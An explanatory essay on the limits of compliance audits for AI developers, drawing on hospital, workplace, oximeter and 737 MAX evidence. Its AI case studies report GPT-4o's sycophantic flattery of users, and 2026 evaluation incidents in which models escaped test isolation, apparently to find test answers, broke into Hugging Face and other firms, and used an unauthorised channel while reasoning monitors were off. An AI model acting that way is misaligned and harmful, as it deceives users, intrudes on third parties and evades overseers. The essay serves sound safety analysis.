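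McCandlish said that relying only on this threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. If so, the proposal is less self-serving than companies' regulatory proposals often are.

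A lower threshold would also become outdated. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁶ / 3ᵗ after *t* years. This reaches 10²⁵ when 3ᵗ = 10, so *t* = ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. At that rate, lowering the threshold tenfold in January 2026 would have kept the same level of ability in scope until early 2028, when the first Illinois audits fall due.

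McCandlish proposes that regulators consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run. Other measures also miss some risks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses limits that developers could set on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how much harm they could do.

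### The argument in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer without proper controls has a 6% chance each year of causing a serious harm, made up of 4% from hazards listed in the standard and 2% from unlisted hazards. (For simplicity, assume the two kinds of harm never happen in the same year.) A conforming developer's controls remove 90% of the listed risk and none of the unlisted risk.

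| | Listed hazards | Unlisted hazards | Total yearly risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer that does not conform | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| Developer that conforms | 0.4% | 2% | 2.4% |

Conforming to the standard cuts the risk by more than half, so the standard is worth having. But five sixths of the remaining risk comes from hazards the standard does not mention.

A customer cannot see whether a developer conforms and has only the audit verdict to go on. Suppose 60% of developers conform, and auditors pass 95% of those and 30% of the others. Before the audit, the customer should estimate the risk at

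0.6 × 2.4% + 0.4 × 6% = 3.84%.

Auditors pass 0.6 × 0.95 = 57% of all developers correctly and 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% wrongly. A developer that has passed therefore has a 57/69, or about 83%, chance of conforming. The estimated risk after a pass is

0.83 × 2.4% + 0.17 × 6% ≈ 3.0%.

So the pass lowers the customer's estimate from 3.8% to 3.0%. A fail would change the estimate more, raising it to about 5.7%.

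If auditors never passed a developer that did not conform, the estimate after a pass would fall to 2.4%. If the auditors stayed as imperfect as they are but the unlisted risk were halved, it would fall to about 2.0%. In this example, a regulator with limited money would do better to spend it on finding missing hazards than on perfecting the audits, provided that halving the unlisted risk cost no more.

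The example also shows a weakness in the fourth premise, that listed hazards make up most of the risk. That was true here, where they made up two thirds of the original risk, but few people would call a 2.4% yearly chance of serious harm safe. The conclusion follows only if the risk from unlisted hazards is small in absolute terms. If that risk had been 0.2% instead of 2%, the auditor's files would have looked the same, but conformity would have cut the total from 4.2% to 0.6%, and a pass would have lowered the customer's estimate from 2.0% to 1.2%.

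### Conformity as a sign of competence

Developers that conform to the rules may be better than others at handling unlisted hazards, although the example assumes they are not. To pass an audit, a company has to keep records, put named people in charge, finish tests on time and correct what goes wrong. A company with those habits is more likely to have someone reading user complaints, who might notice that several people have stopped seeing their friends. Controls such as releasing a model to a few users first, keeping good logs and being able to withdraw the model within an hour also limit the damage from problems the developer did not foresee.

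Suppose conforming developers have an unlisted risk of 1% and the others 3.5%. The average is still 2%, and the customer's estimate before the audit is still 3.84%, but a pass now lowers that estimate to about 2.5%, a drop of 1.4 percentage points instead of 0.8. If competence at following the rules carries over this strongly to unlisted risks, customers are right to infer more from a certificate than it certifies.

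To measure how strongly passing an audit is linked to safety, researchers have to look beyond the audits and compare the later records of companies that passed and companies that didn't, as they have attempted in other industries. The link is also likely to weaken as passing becomes more valuable. While certificates are optional and bring in little business, the companies that seek them are probably the careful ones. Once laws or large customers require them, a careless company has good reason to hire people skilled at passing audits.

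A company can also keep a modest document for auditors and a more demanding one for itself. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, has accused it of being the first developer to do so, saying that it supplemented its Responsible Scaling Policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on models used inside the company (reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. This arrangement need not make the company less safe, because staff may still follow the stricter document. But an auditor who checked only the compliance framework would learn little about whether they did, so a pass would be a poor guide to the company's competence.

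A more serious worry is that lists draw effort away from whatever is not on them. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* warns that organisations which concentrate on compliance can overlook weaknesses that the standards don't mention, and feel secure when they aren't. It also cites earlier research suggesting that rewards and penalties for meeting a minimum standard may not encourage anyone to go beyond it. Economists call this the multitasking problem. If an employer rewards only the part of a job that is easy to measure, a sensible employee neglects the rest. Suppose the invented developer has ten safety researchers, four of whom look for problems nobody has thought of. Before an audit, the company might move three of those four to the classifier tests, because the auditor would report a missing test but not a problem that the researchers had failed to think of.

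How much this matters depends on how much risk the audit itself removes. In the numerical example, the listed controls remove 3.6 percentage points of risk, so they would do more harm than good only if the unlisted risk rose from 2% to above 5.6%, which seems unlikely. But many developers would run most of those controls without an audit. If the audit itself removes only half a point, by catching lapses, a rise in unlisted risk from 2% to 2.5% would cancel the benefit. The concern is therefore greatest for careful developers, which gain least from an audit and probably had the most people doing open-ended work.

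### Standards that require a search

A standard can reduce this problem by requiring a search for new hazards. Car makers already use two such standards.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing in a vehicle has broken. A camera might work as designed and still fail to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. The maker must reduce the number of known hazardous situations, for example by redesigning the car, and look for unknown ones through simulation and road testing. It must also argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

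Under UL 4600, a 2020 American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, the maker writes a safety case and works through long lists of prompts about things other engineers have overlooked. The maker must address many of these prompts or explain why they don't apply. The maker also tracks indicators that would show, once the product is in use, that an assumption in the safety case was wrong. The standard sets no pass mark for how well the vehicle drives.

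The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also run a structured process to identify other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, and their testing must include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour. If the invented developer had signed the code, its staff would have had to consider the model's effects on public health, and might have thought of the lonely users.

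These duties largely meet the objection that an audit covers only a fixed list, because the list now includes a search for hazards that are not on it. A company that moved all its researchers to the classifier tests would now fail the audit. But an auditor can check whether the search took place, who took part and how long they spent, not whether they found the hazards that were there. A conscientious two-week search and a perfunctory one may leave similar minutes. The company also still has an incentive, described by Coglianese and Lazer, to leave costly hazards off the record.

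Statistics can give an auditor limited help in judging how complete a list of known harms is. Suppose a developer collects 2,000 reports of harm from users and sorts them by kind, and 30 of the kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of reports, which here is 30/2,000, or 1.5%. An auditor could check whether this figure falls over time, which would be some evidence that the list is becoming more complete.

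The estimate assumes that future reports will resemble past ones, so a new model may make it worthless. It also depends on how finely the staff divide the reports into categories, and it gives a harmless oddity the same weight as a disaster. People who don't realise the chatbot has harmed them will not report anything. Car makers have an easier task, since a car only has to drive and roads change slowly. People use general-purpose models in more situations than anyone can list, and developers replace their models within months.

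### Judging the safety claim itself

A reviewer can also set the list aside and ask whether the developer's claim to be safe is justified. METR published such an adequacy review on 20 October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July.

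Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. No compliance auditor would have recorded that reason. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that the company left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

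A compliance auditor could have checked whether Anthropic published the same report on time and covered the required subjects, and might well have found that it did. METR's review shows that the report's conclusion could stop being true once a more capable model arrived, because the risk would rise even if every control kept running exactly as before.

A reviewer who tests the argument can also find a hazard missing from it. METR found one in May 2026 when it reviewed the section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic's argument was about full automation, but METR pointed out that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before that stage, which could also contribute to a catastrophe. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was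 very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Reviews like these come closest to testing the fourth premise, but they depend heavily on what the reviewer sees. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They also reviewed only the section on misalignment, which is about models working against human control. The lonely users would not have come up there, because a chatbot can keep someone talking without trying to work against human control.

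More access does not settle every question. METR later had far more confidential material when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it reported that much of the evidence Anthropic went on to redact had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure what that evidence meant. Two competent reviewers could read the same files and reach different conclusions about safety. They would be much less likely to disagree about whether a test took place before a launch.

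Cotra, who worked on one of METR's investigations, thinks that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company has published a set of claims covering all the important questions. A reviewer who checks a company's claims one by one will tend to miss whatever the company missed. Cotra would rather have outsiders form their own hypotheses about what could go wrong and find creative ways to test them. At the invented developer, such an investigator might compare how often heavy users mention their friends before and after a model's release, but only if someone already suspected that friendships were worth examining.

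## What the records of other industries show

AI audits are too new for anyone to have compared the later safety records of developers that passed with those of developers that didn't, but researchers have made such comparisons for hospitals and workplaces. The evidence on hospitals is mixed. Certified workplaces tend to be somewhat safer, partly because workplaces that were already safer are more likely to apply for certification. Medicine and aviation also have well-documented cases of products that passed the required checks and then endangered people.

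### Hospital accreditation

To treat patients under Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for older people, a hospital must show that it meets federal conditions. It can do so through accreditation by a private body, usually the Joint Commission, or through inspection by a state agency. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that relied on state inspectors, using the records of 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over and adjusting for how ill the patients were.

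Among patients with the 15 medical conditions studied, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected ones. The difference fell short of the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance, though four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients would matter a great deal if accreditation had prevented them. Death rates after six kinds of surgery were 2.4% at both types of hospital. Accredited hospitals had fewer medical readmissions (22.4% against 23.2%), but patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

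The study's main weakness is that inspectors visited both groups, so it compares two kinds of checking and can't show what would happen without any. The hospitals also chose whether to seek accreditation. In KFF Health News' *Benefit Of Multimillion-Dollar Industry That Accredits Hospitals Called Into Question In Study* (2018), Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, said that large, wealthy hospitals were more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation. If those hospitals would have had slightly better results anyway, the benefit of accreditation is even smaller than the measured difference.

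In a column for the American College of Surgeons, Pellegrini (2019) objected that studies should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. He also cited a count of 170 published analyses of accreditation or certification, of which 135 were favourable and four negative. This objection is partly fair because a hospital might improve its infection control without much effect on its overall death rate. But the count gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large one, and researchers are more likely to publish favourable results.

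Later research has not settled the question. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits, five reported no benefit, and none reported overall harm. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* found that heart attack patients in South Korea were somewhat less likely to die at accredited hospitals, but were not discharged sooner or readmitted less often.

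*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) tracked hospitals over time alongside a comparison group and found no significant overall improvement after accreditation. Deaths in hospital may have risen. Deaths also rose among heart attack patients, who are all seriously ill to begin with, so it seems less likely that accredited hospitals were simply receiving sicker patients. In the United States, *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026) compared hospitals accredited by two different bodies and found few differences. It concluded that accreditation status alone does not reliably predict better patient safety.

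Inspections themselves may have a small effect. The Joint Commission arrives unannounced, so the week of its visit is close to random. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The 30-day death rate was 7.03% for inspection weeks and 7.21% for the others. Comparing each hospital with itself largely avoids the selection problem. The most likely explanation is that staff were more careful while inspectors were in the building, and the effect seems to have worn off once they left.

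### Workplace certificates

OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace health and safety, resembles ISO/IEC 42001 in requiring procedures instead of results. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data for individual American workplaces. It matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, then compared how injuries changed in each group. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any gap that already existed between the groups and any trend they shared.

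Certification cut injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20%, and cut those that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by an estimated 24%. The workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. The main weakness of these estimates is that matching certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones can't account for everything that changes at the same time as certification. A new manager might apply for the certificate and also replace the most dangerous machines, in which case the new machines would explain some of the reduction. The injury data also come from employers' own records. A certified workplace may record injuries more carefully, which would hide part of the benefit. It may also feel more pressure to keep the numbers low, which could make the benefit look larger than it is.

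Firms that apply for safety certification are not always the safer ones. Among 5,147 Spanish firms, certificates for OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard, were more common in industries with worse accident rates, perhaps because customers in dangerous trades ask for them. Certification was only weakly associated with fewer accidents.

ISO 9001, a quality management standard, offers a rough test of whether good management also helps with problems a standard doesn't target. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were far more likely to stay in business, and the survivors grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. So managing quality may also improve safety, but much less than a customer might hope. Even the business results are hard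 to interpret, because a company that expects to grow has a good reason to get a certificate that large customers demand.

The difference between selection and effect matters for policy. Suppose ordinary workplaces have 5 injuries a year per 100 workers, and those about to seek a certificate have 4. If certification then cuts injuries by 20%, the certified workplaces will have 3.2. A buyer who picks a certified supplier gets a rate 36% below the ordinary one, whatever the cause. A legislature that makes certification compulsory can expect to cut the ordinary rate by only 20%, from 5 to 4, and perhaps by less, since reluctant firms may do the minimum.

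Most of these studies measured harms that the standards were written to prevent, such as workplace injuries, so they test whether the listed controls work and provide little evidence about unlisted hazards. Death rates are a partial exception, because a hospital counts a death whatever the cause. A new hazard could raise the rate, but the rate would not show what the hazard was.

### Pulse oximeters

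A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It shines red and infrared light through the skin and compares how much of each gets through, because blood that is rich in oxygen absorbs more infrared and less red. The more accurate method is to take blood from an artery, which is invasive. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs light too. The oximeter's calculation should cancel this out, but according to FDA's *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters* (2024), it appears not to do so sufficiently. (The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration.)

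A company that wants to sell a medical oximeter in the United States usually has to show the FDA that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In the supporting tests, volunteers breathe air with reduced oxygen while researchers compare the oximeter's readings with arterial blood samples. The FDA's 2013 guidance recommended at least ten volunteers, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more.

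The FDA judged accuracy by the root mean square error, which for *n* pairs of readings is

√(Σ(oximeter reading − blood reading)² / *n*).

For most finger sensors, the guidance recommended an error of no more than 3 percentage points, calculated across all the volunteers together. If an oximeter is off by 2 points for eight light-skinned volunteers and by 4 points for two dark-skinned ones, with the same number of readings from each volunteer, the average squared error is (8 × 4 + 2 × 16) / 10 = 6.4. The square root is about 2.5, so the oximeter passes. With five volunteers in each group, the error would be about 3.2 and the same device would fail.

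In December 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues published a study of hospital records that compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes. They counted how often patients with an oximeter reading of 92% to 96%, which doctors would usually find reassuring, had a saturation below 88% on the blood test, which is low enough to need treatment. At the University of Michigan's hospital, this happened in 11.7% of these readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In a second set of records from 178 hospitals, the rates were 17.0% and 6.2%.

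*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* points out that Sjoding and colleagues combined readings from several manufacturers, so their results can't show which oximeters were at fault. The study also used patients' recorded race and did not measure skin colour. But *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (2022) also found the gap on the general wards of US veterans' hospitals. There is less evidence on how much harm the missed cases did. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a 2024 review, found that patients with undetected low oxygen fared worse, but found too little evidence for firm conclusions about racial differences in the consequences.

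Researchers first reported the problem nearly 40 years ago, according to a medical journal commentary summarised in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, and laboratory tests found it again in 2005. By 2013 the FDA knew enough to ask for dark-skinned volunteers. The standard named the hazard but set a poor test for it, so an auditor who checked that a company had tested two dark-skinned people would have found nothing wrong.

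Some manufacturers may not have done even that much. Sleep Review's *Few manufacturers test pulse oximeters* reports that only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 contained any term relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the guidance. A summary can leave out a test that took place, so the figure doesn't show how many companies skipped testing. The guidance was only a recommendation, so a company could ignore it and still get its oximeter cleared.

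Complaints were not much help either. The FDA counted 12,248 adverse event reports about oximeters between 2000 and October 2023, and identified 101 that related to inaccurate readings. A patient whose oximeter wrongly shows a normal oxygen level has no reason to complain about it.

The FDA warned patients and doctors about the problem in February 2021, paid for new studies and held two expert meetings. In January 2025 it issued *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft that would replace its 2013 guidance. In the draft, the FDA recommends that companies test oximeters on at least 150 volunteers, up from ten, and check whether accuracy differs by skin tone. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA also plans to list online the oximeters labelled as performing equally well across skin tones. But the draft is still not binding, and it doesn't cover the "general wellness" oximeters that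 many pharmacies sell.

In October 2026 the FDA put the final version on its second-tier list of priorities for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Almost six years after Sjoding and colleagues published clear evidence of a fault in the test, the FDA still had not finished replacing it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor gave a wrong reading, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, then do it again five seconds after the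 pilots had corrected it.

Boeing had to classify how dangerous this fault would be, which determined how strong the protections had to be. It chose "major", two levels below "catastrophic". This choice depended on the assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the movement, act immediately to counter it and need no exceptional skill to do so, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency.

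These assumptions came from official guidance. The FAA's instructions for test flights often allow one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found that manufacturers were using these times as a design assumption. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), gives the calculation for MCAS. The software moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot should be able to overcome.

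The panel found no studies to support the four-second figure. The three-second reaction time dates back to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A test pilot also knows which fault is coming, while an airline pilot on a routine flight doesn't expect one. A NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer to react than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the problem.

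Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating a faulty sensor. The pilots therefore never faced the other alarms that a bad sensor would set off. On the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts appeared because the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On the Lion Air flight, the first automatic movement lasted ten seconds, and MCAS later pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. A different crew had met the same fault on that aircraft's previous flight, switched off the electric controls for the stabiliser and landed safely. Pilots could therefore respond as Boeing assumed, but the safety case depended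 on almost every crew doing so quickly.

The panel also criticized how Boeing and the FAA checked compliance. Boeing presented each change separately and showed that it met each relevant regulation. Because the 737 MAX was a modified version of an approved aircraft, the rules required a new check only of what had changed and what the changes affected. The angle sensor had not changed, so it was not rechecked, even though MCAS had made a fault in it far more dangerous.

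Boeing's failure analysis had a similar gap. It examined only the worst combination of sensor failures, which was already classed as catastrophic, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS and missed what one bad sensor could do. The panel concluded that concentrating on many small details may have left less opportunity to see the whole. Its chair wrote that complying with every rule "does not necessarily ensure safety" when the rules do not cover every scenario.

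Boeing may not have met all the rules. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had correctly followed the procedure for deciding which regulations applied. But Boeing never assessed MCAS against a regulation on equipment that flight crews use, and the panel couldn't work out how the autopilot met another requirement.

Incomplete disclosure also complicates the case. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived an FAA group about the speeds at which MCAS could operate. That group was responsible for training requirements. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a charge of conspiracy to defraud the FAA. Other FAA staff had received some information about MCAS, but it was scattered across documents and among groups that had little contact with one another. The FAA had also delegated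 much of the approval work to Boeing employees. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's approval organisation, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45.

The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. If so, better disclosure might have prevented the crashes under the same rules. But Boeing did not invent the four-second assumption, and an honest, fully informed auditor who checked its calculation against the FAA's guidance would have accepted it. The weak assumption and the poor disclosure both contributed, and the evidence doesn't show whether fixing only one would have prevented the crashes.

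Certification can be useful even though it did not prevent these two crashes. The panel gave the FAA's certification process much of the credit for a worldwide rate of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, averaged over five years.

In two other famous scandals, companies passed checks they should have failed because they hid that they were breaking the rules. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. The French company PIP filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone and concealed it from the body that certified its quality system.

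### What carries over to AI developers

The certification studies apply best to AI developers where they concern how an organisation is run. A developer may keep the same managers and habits for years, so the evidence on OHSAS 18001 gives some reason to expect certification to modestly reduce the harms a developer already tracks. Findings about particular products apply less well, because AI developers soon replace their models. An oximeter works the same way for years, which gives researchers time to discover a fault and warn its users.

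AI also lacks aviation's long accident record, and there are few large developers to compare. Suppose researchers followed equal numbers of audited and unaudited developers, and audits cut serious incidents by 20%, as certification did for workplace injuries. If the unaudited group had *N* incidents, the expected gap between the groups would be 0.2*N*, with a typical chance variation of about √(1.8*N*). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the expected gap must be about 2.8 times the chance variation, so *N* must be about 350. The researchers would need more than 600 serious incidents across both groups, which is too many to wait for. They could detect a 20% reduction much sooner in minor harms, such as wrong answers about medicines, if developers agreed to count them in the same way.

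For decades, regulators have revised aviation standards after accidents, while AI standards are only a few years old and probably have more gaps. But an old standard can preserve a bad assumption, such as the three-second reaction time. An AI developer can at least rewrite its own framework within weeks, whereas the FDA has spent years revising its oximeter guidance.

An auditor of the invented developer could apply some of these lessons now. The oximeter test shows why the auditor should ask for the classifiers' results for each language separately. If 95% of the test attacks are in English, the classifiers can block 98% of all attacks and still miss a third of the attacks in other languages.

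The 737 MAX crashes suggest that auditors should test any safeguard that depends on a person reacting correctly. Suppose the framework requires a staff member to approve each risky command before an AI agent runs it. The auditor can easily confirm that every command in the log has an approval. But if most approvals came within three seconds, the staff probably weren't reading the commands. A better test would be to insert a few harmful commands, contained so that they can't do damage, without warning near the end of a busy shift, and count how many the staff approve.

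The auditor should also look for parts that nobody re-examined because they had not changed. A developer might connect a well-tested model to a new tool for sending email, test only the tool, and reuse the model's old results. Each part would have a valid test record, but nobody would know whether a malicious email could make the model forward private files. If the framework doesn't require testing the two together, the developer still conforms to it, and the auditor can only point out the gap.

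## AI systems that met the rules and caused harm

Most of the AI systems in this section had never had an outside compliance audit when the harm happened. For those systems, "met the rules" means that the developer says it followed its own procedures or that a regulator allowed the product onto the market, and even that is sometimes disputed. Comparing the cases requires the same five facts about each: which written rule applied, whether the developer followed it and who checked, what harm resulted, why the rule missed the harm, and how the harm was discovered.

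### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of its GPT-4o model that was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, but did not say how many people the update had harmed.

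OpenAI's release procedure set out the checks for each update, and its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. In its account, OpenAI mentions no outside check of the update against either document.

The model generally did well on stored sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model at length, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance. OpenAI weighed the good results against its testers'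 unease and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a poor check for this fault. The update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI used the same kind of rating to judge its trials. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for users.

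OpenAI had also tested several changes separately, and each looked beneficial. It believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. This resembles Boeing's habit of presenting each change to the 737 MAX separately, except that OpenAI did test the combined model before launch, though not for sycophancy.

An auditor of the release procedure would have found that the checks were complete and that authorized people had made the decision, and would have had good reason to pass the company. OpenAI had named the hazard in its Model Spec, but the checks that decided the launch came from a different document. An auditor who tested the model against the Model Spec might have caught the problem, but only by building the sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked.

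Users noticed the update's flattery quickly because it was easy to see and so many people use ChatGPT. OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and could tell by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. A model that gradually drew lonely users away from their friends would not cause a similar burst of complaints.

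Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, based on testers' judgement even when the metrics look good. The sycophancy test is easy to audit, but the wider commitment is more likely to catch a different fault in future. An auditor could check the commitment by collecting every doubt that testers raised and finding out who answered it before launch.

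### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Developers test how well their models can attack computers to decide which safeguards to use. In 2026 some of these tests caused damage. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that models being tested had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to the test. The models obtained some private data and gained extensive access to the platform's servers. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network.

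Anthropic then searched its records. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) said that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations and, in the most serious case, reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. CNN reported a case at Meta in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), and The Indian Express reported cases at Google in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

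An audit might have prevented some of these incidents. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left a connection open. An auditor could have found it by trying to load an ordinary website from a test machine. OpenAI had cut off direct access and tested the barrier, but its models got through by exploiting software flaws that nobody knew about. An auditor who tried the same check there would have found that the website didn't load and recorded that the control worked.

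Reading test records would have been a much less efficient way to find the problem. The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July involved six runs out of 141,006. An auditor who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. The list of runs was also incomplete, because Anthropic had missed a set of transcripts. It found the fourth incident among them, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

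AI models can't always be isolated during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in one of its tests. According to figures carried by Euronext, the institute ran the test 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. A rule requiring sealed test environments would not have covered this test, but a rule on monitoring could have.

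### Which rules covered the tests

Whether OpenAI followed its own frontier AI framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, is disputed. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. If its capability was High, the limit on release did not apply to the test, but if it was Critical, OpenAI needed sufficient safeguards during development.

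Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the model may have crossed the Critical line. This is open to argument because the threshold refers to finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it is unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. The framework is also partly circular, because the safeguards a model needs depend on its capabilities, which the company runs the test to discover. A new model may therefore have the fewest safeguards when its developer knows least about it.

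OpenAI had switched off some protections because testers can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to attack. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring the model. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, did not run on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

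In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed models communicating through an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that after another alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI already had an incident response plan, so an auditor could have traced a few earlier alerts through it and checked whether they reached anyone with the authority to stop a test.

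OpenAI has since made some of these duties much more specific. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also now requires monitoring when its more capable models use tools in training or tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at roughly 20%. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is also rewriting the framework itself, partly because its forthcoming Astra model may have reached the Critical threshold.

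OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but these help little in judging the incidents because none confirms that a particular test machine is offline. Without published compliance reviews, the public cannot compare the incidents with an independent assessment of whether the developers followed the rules.

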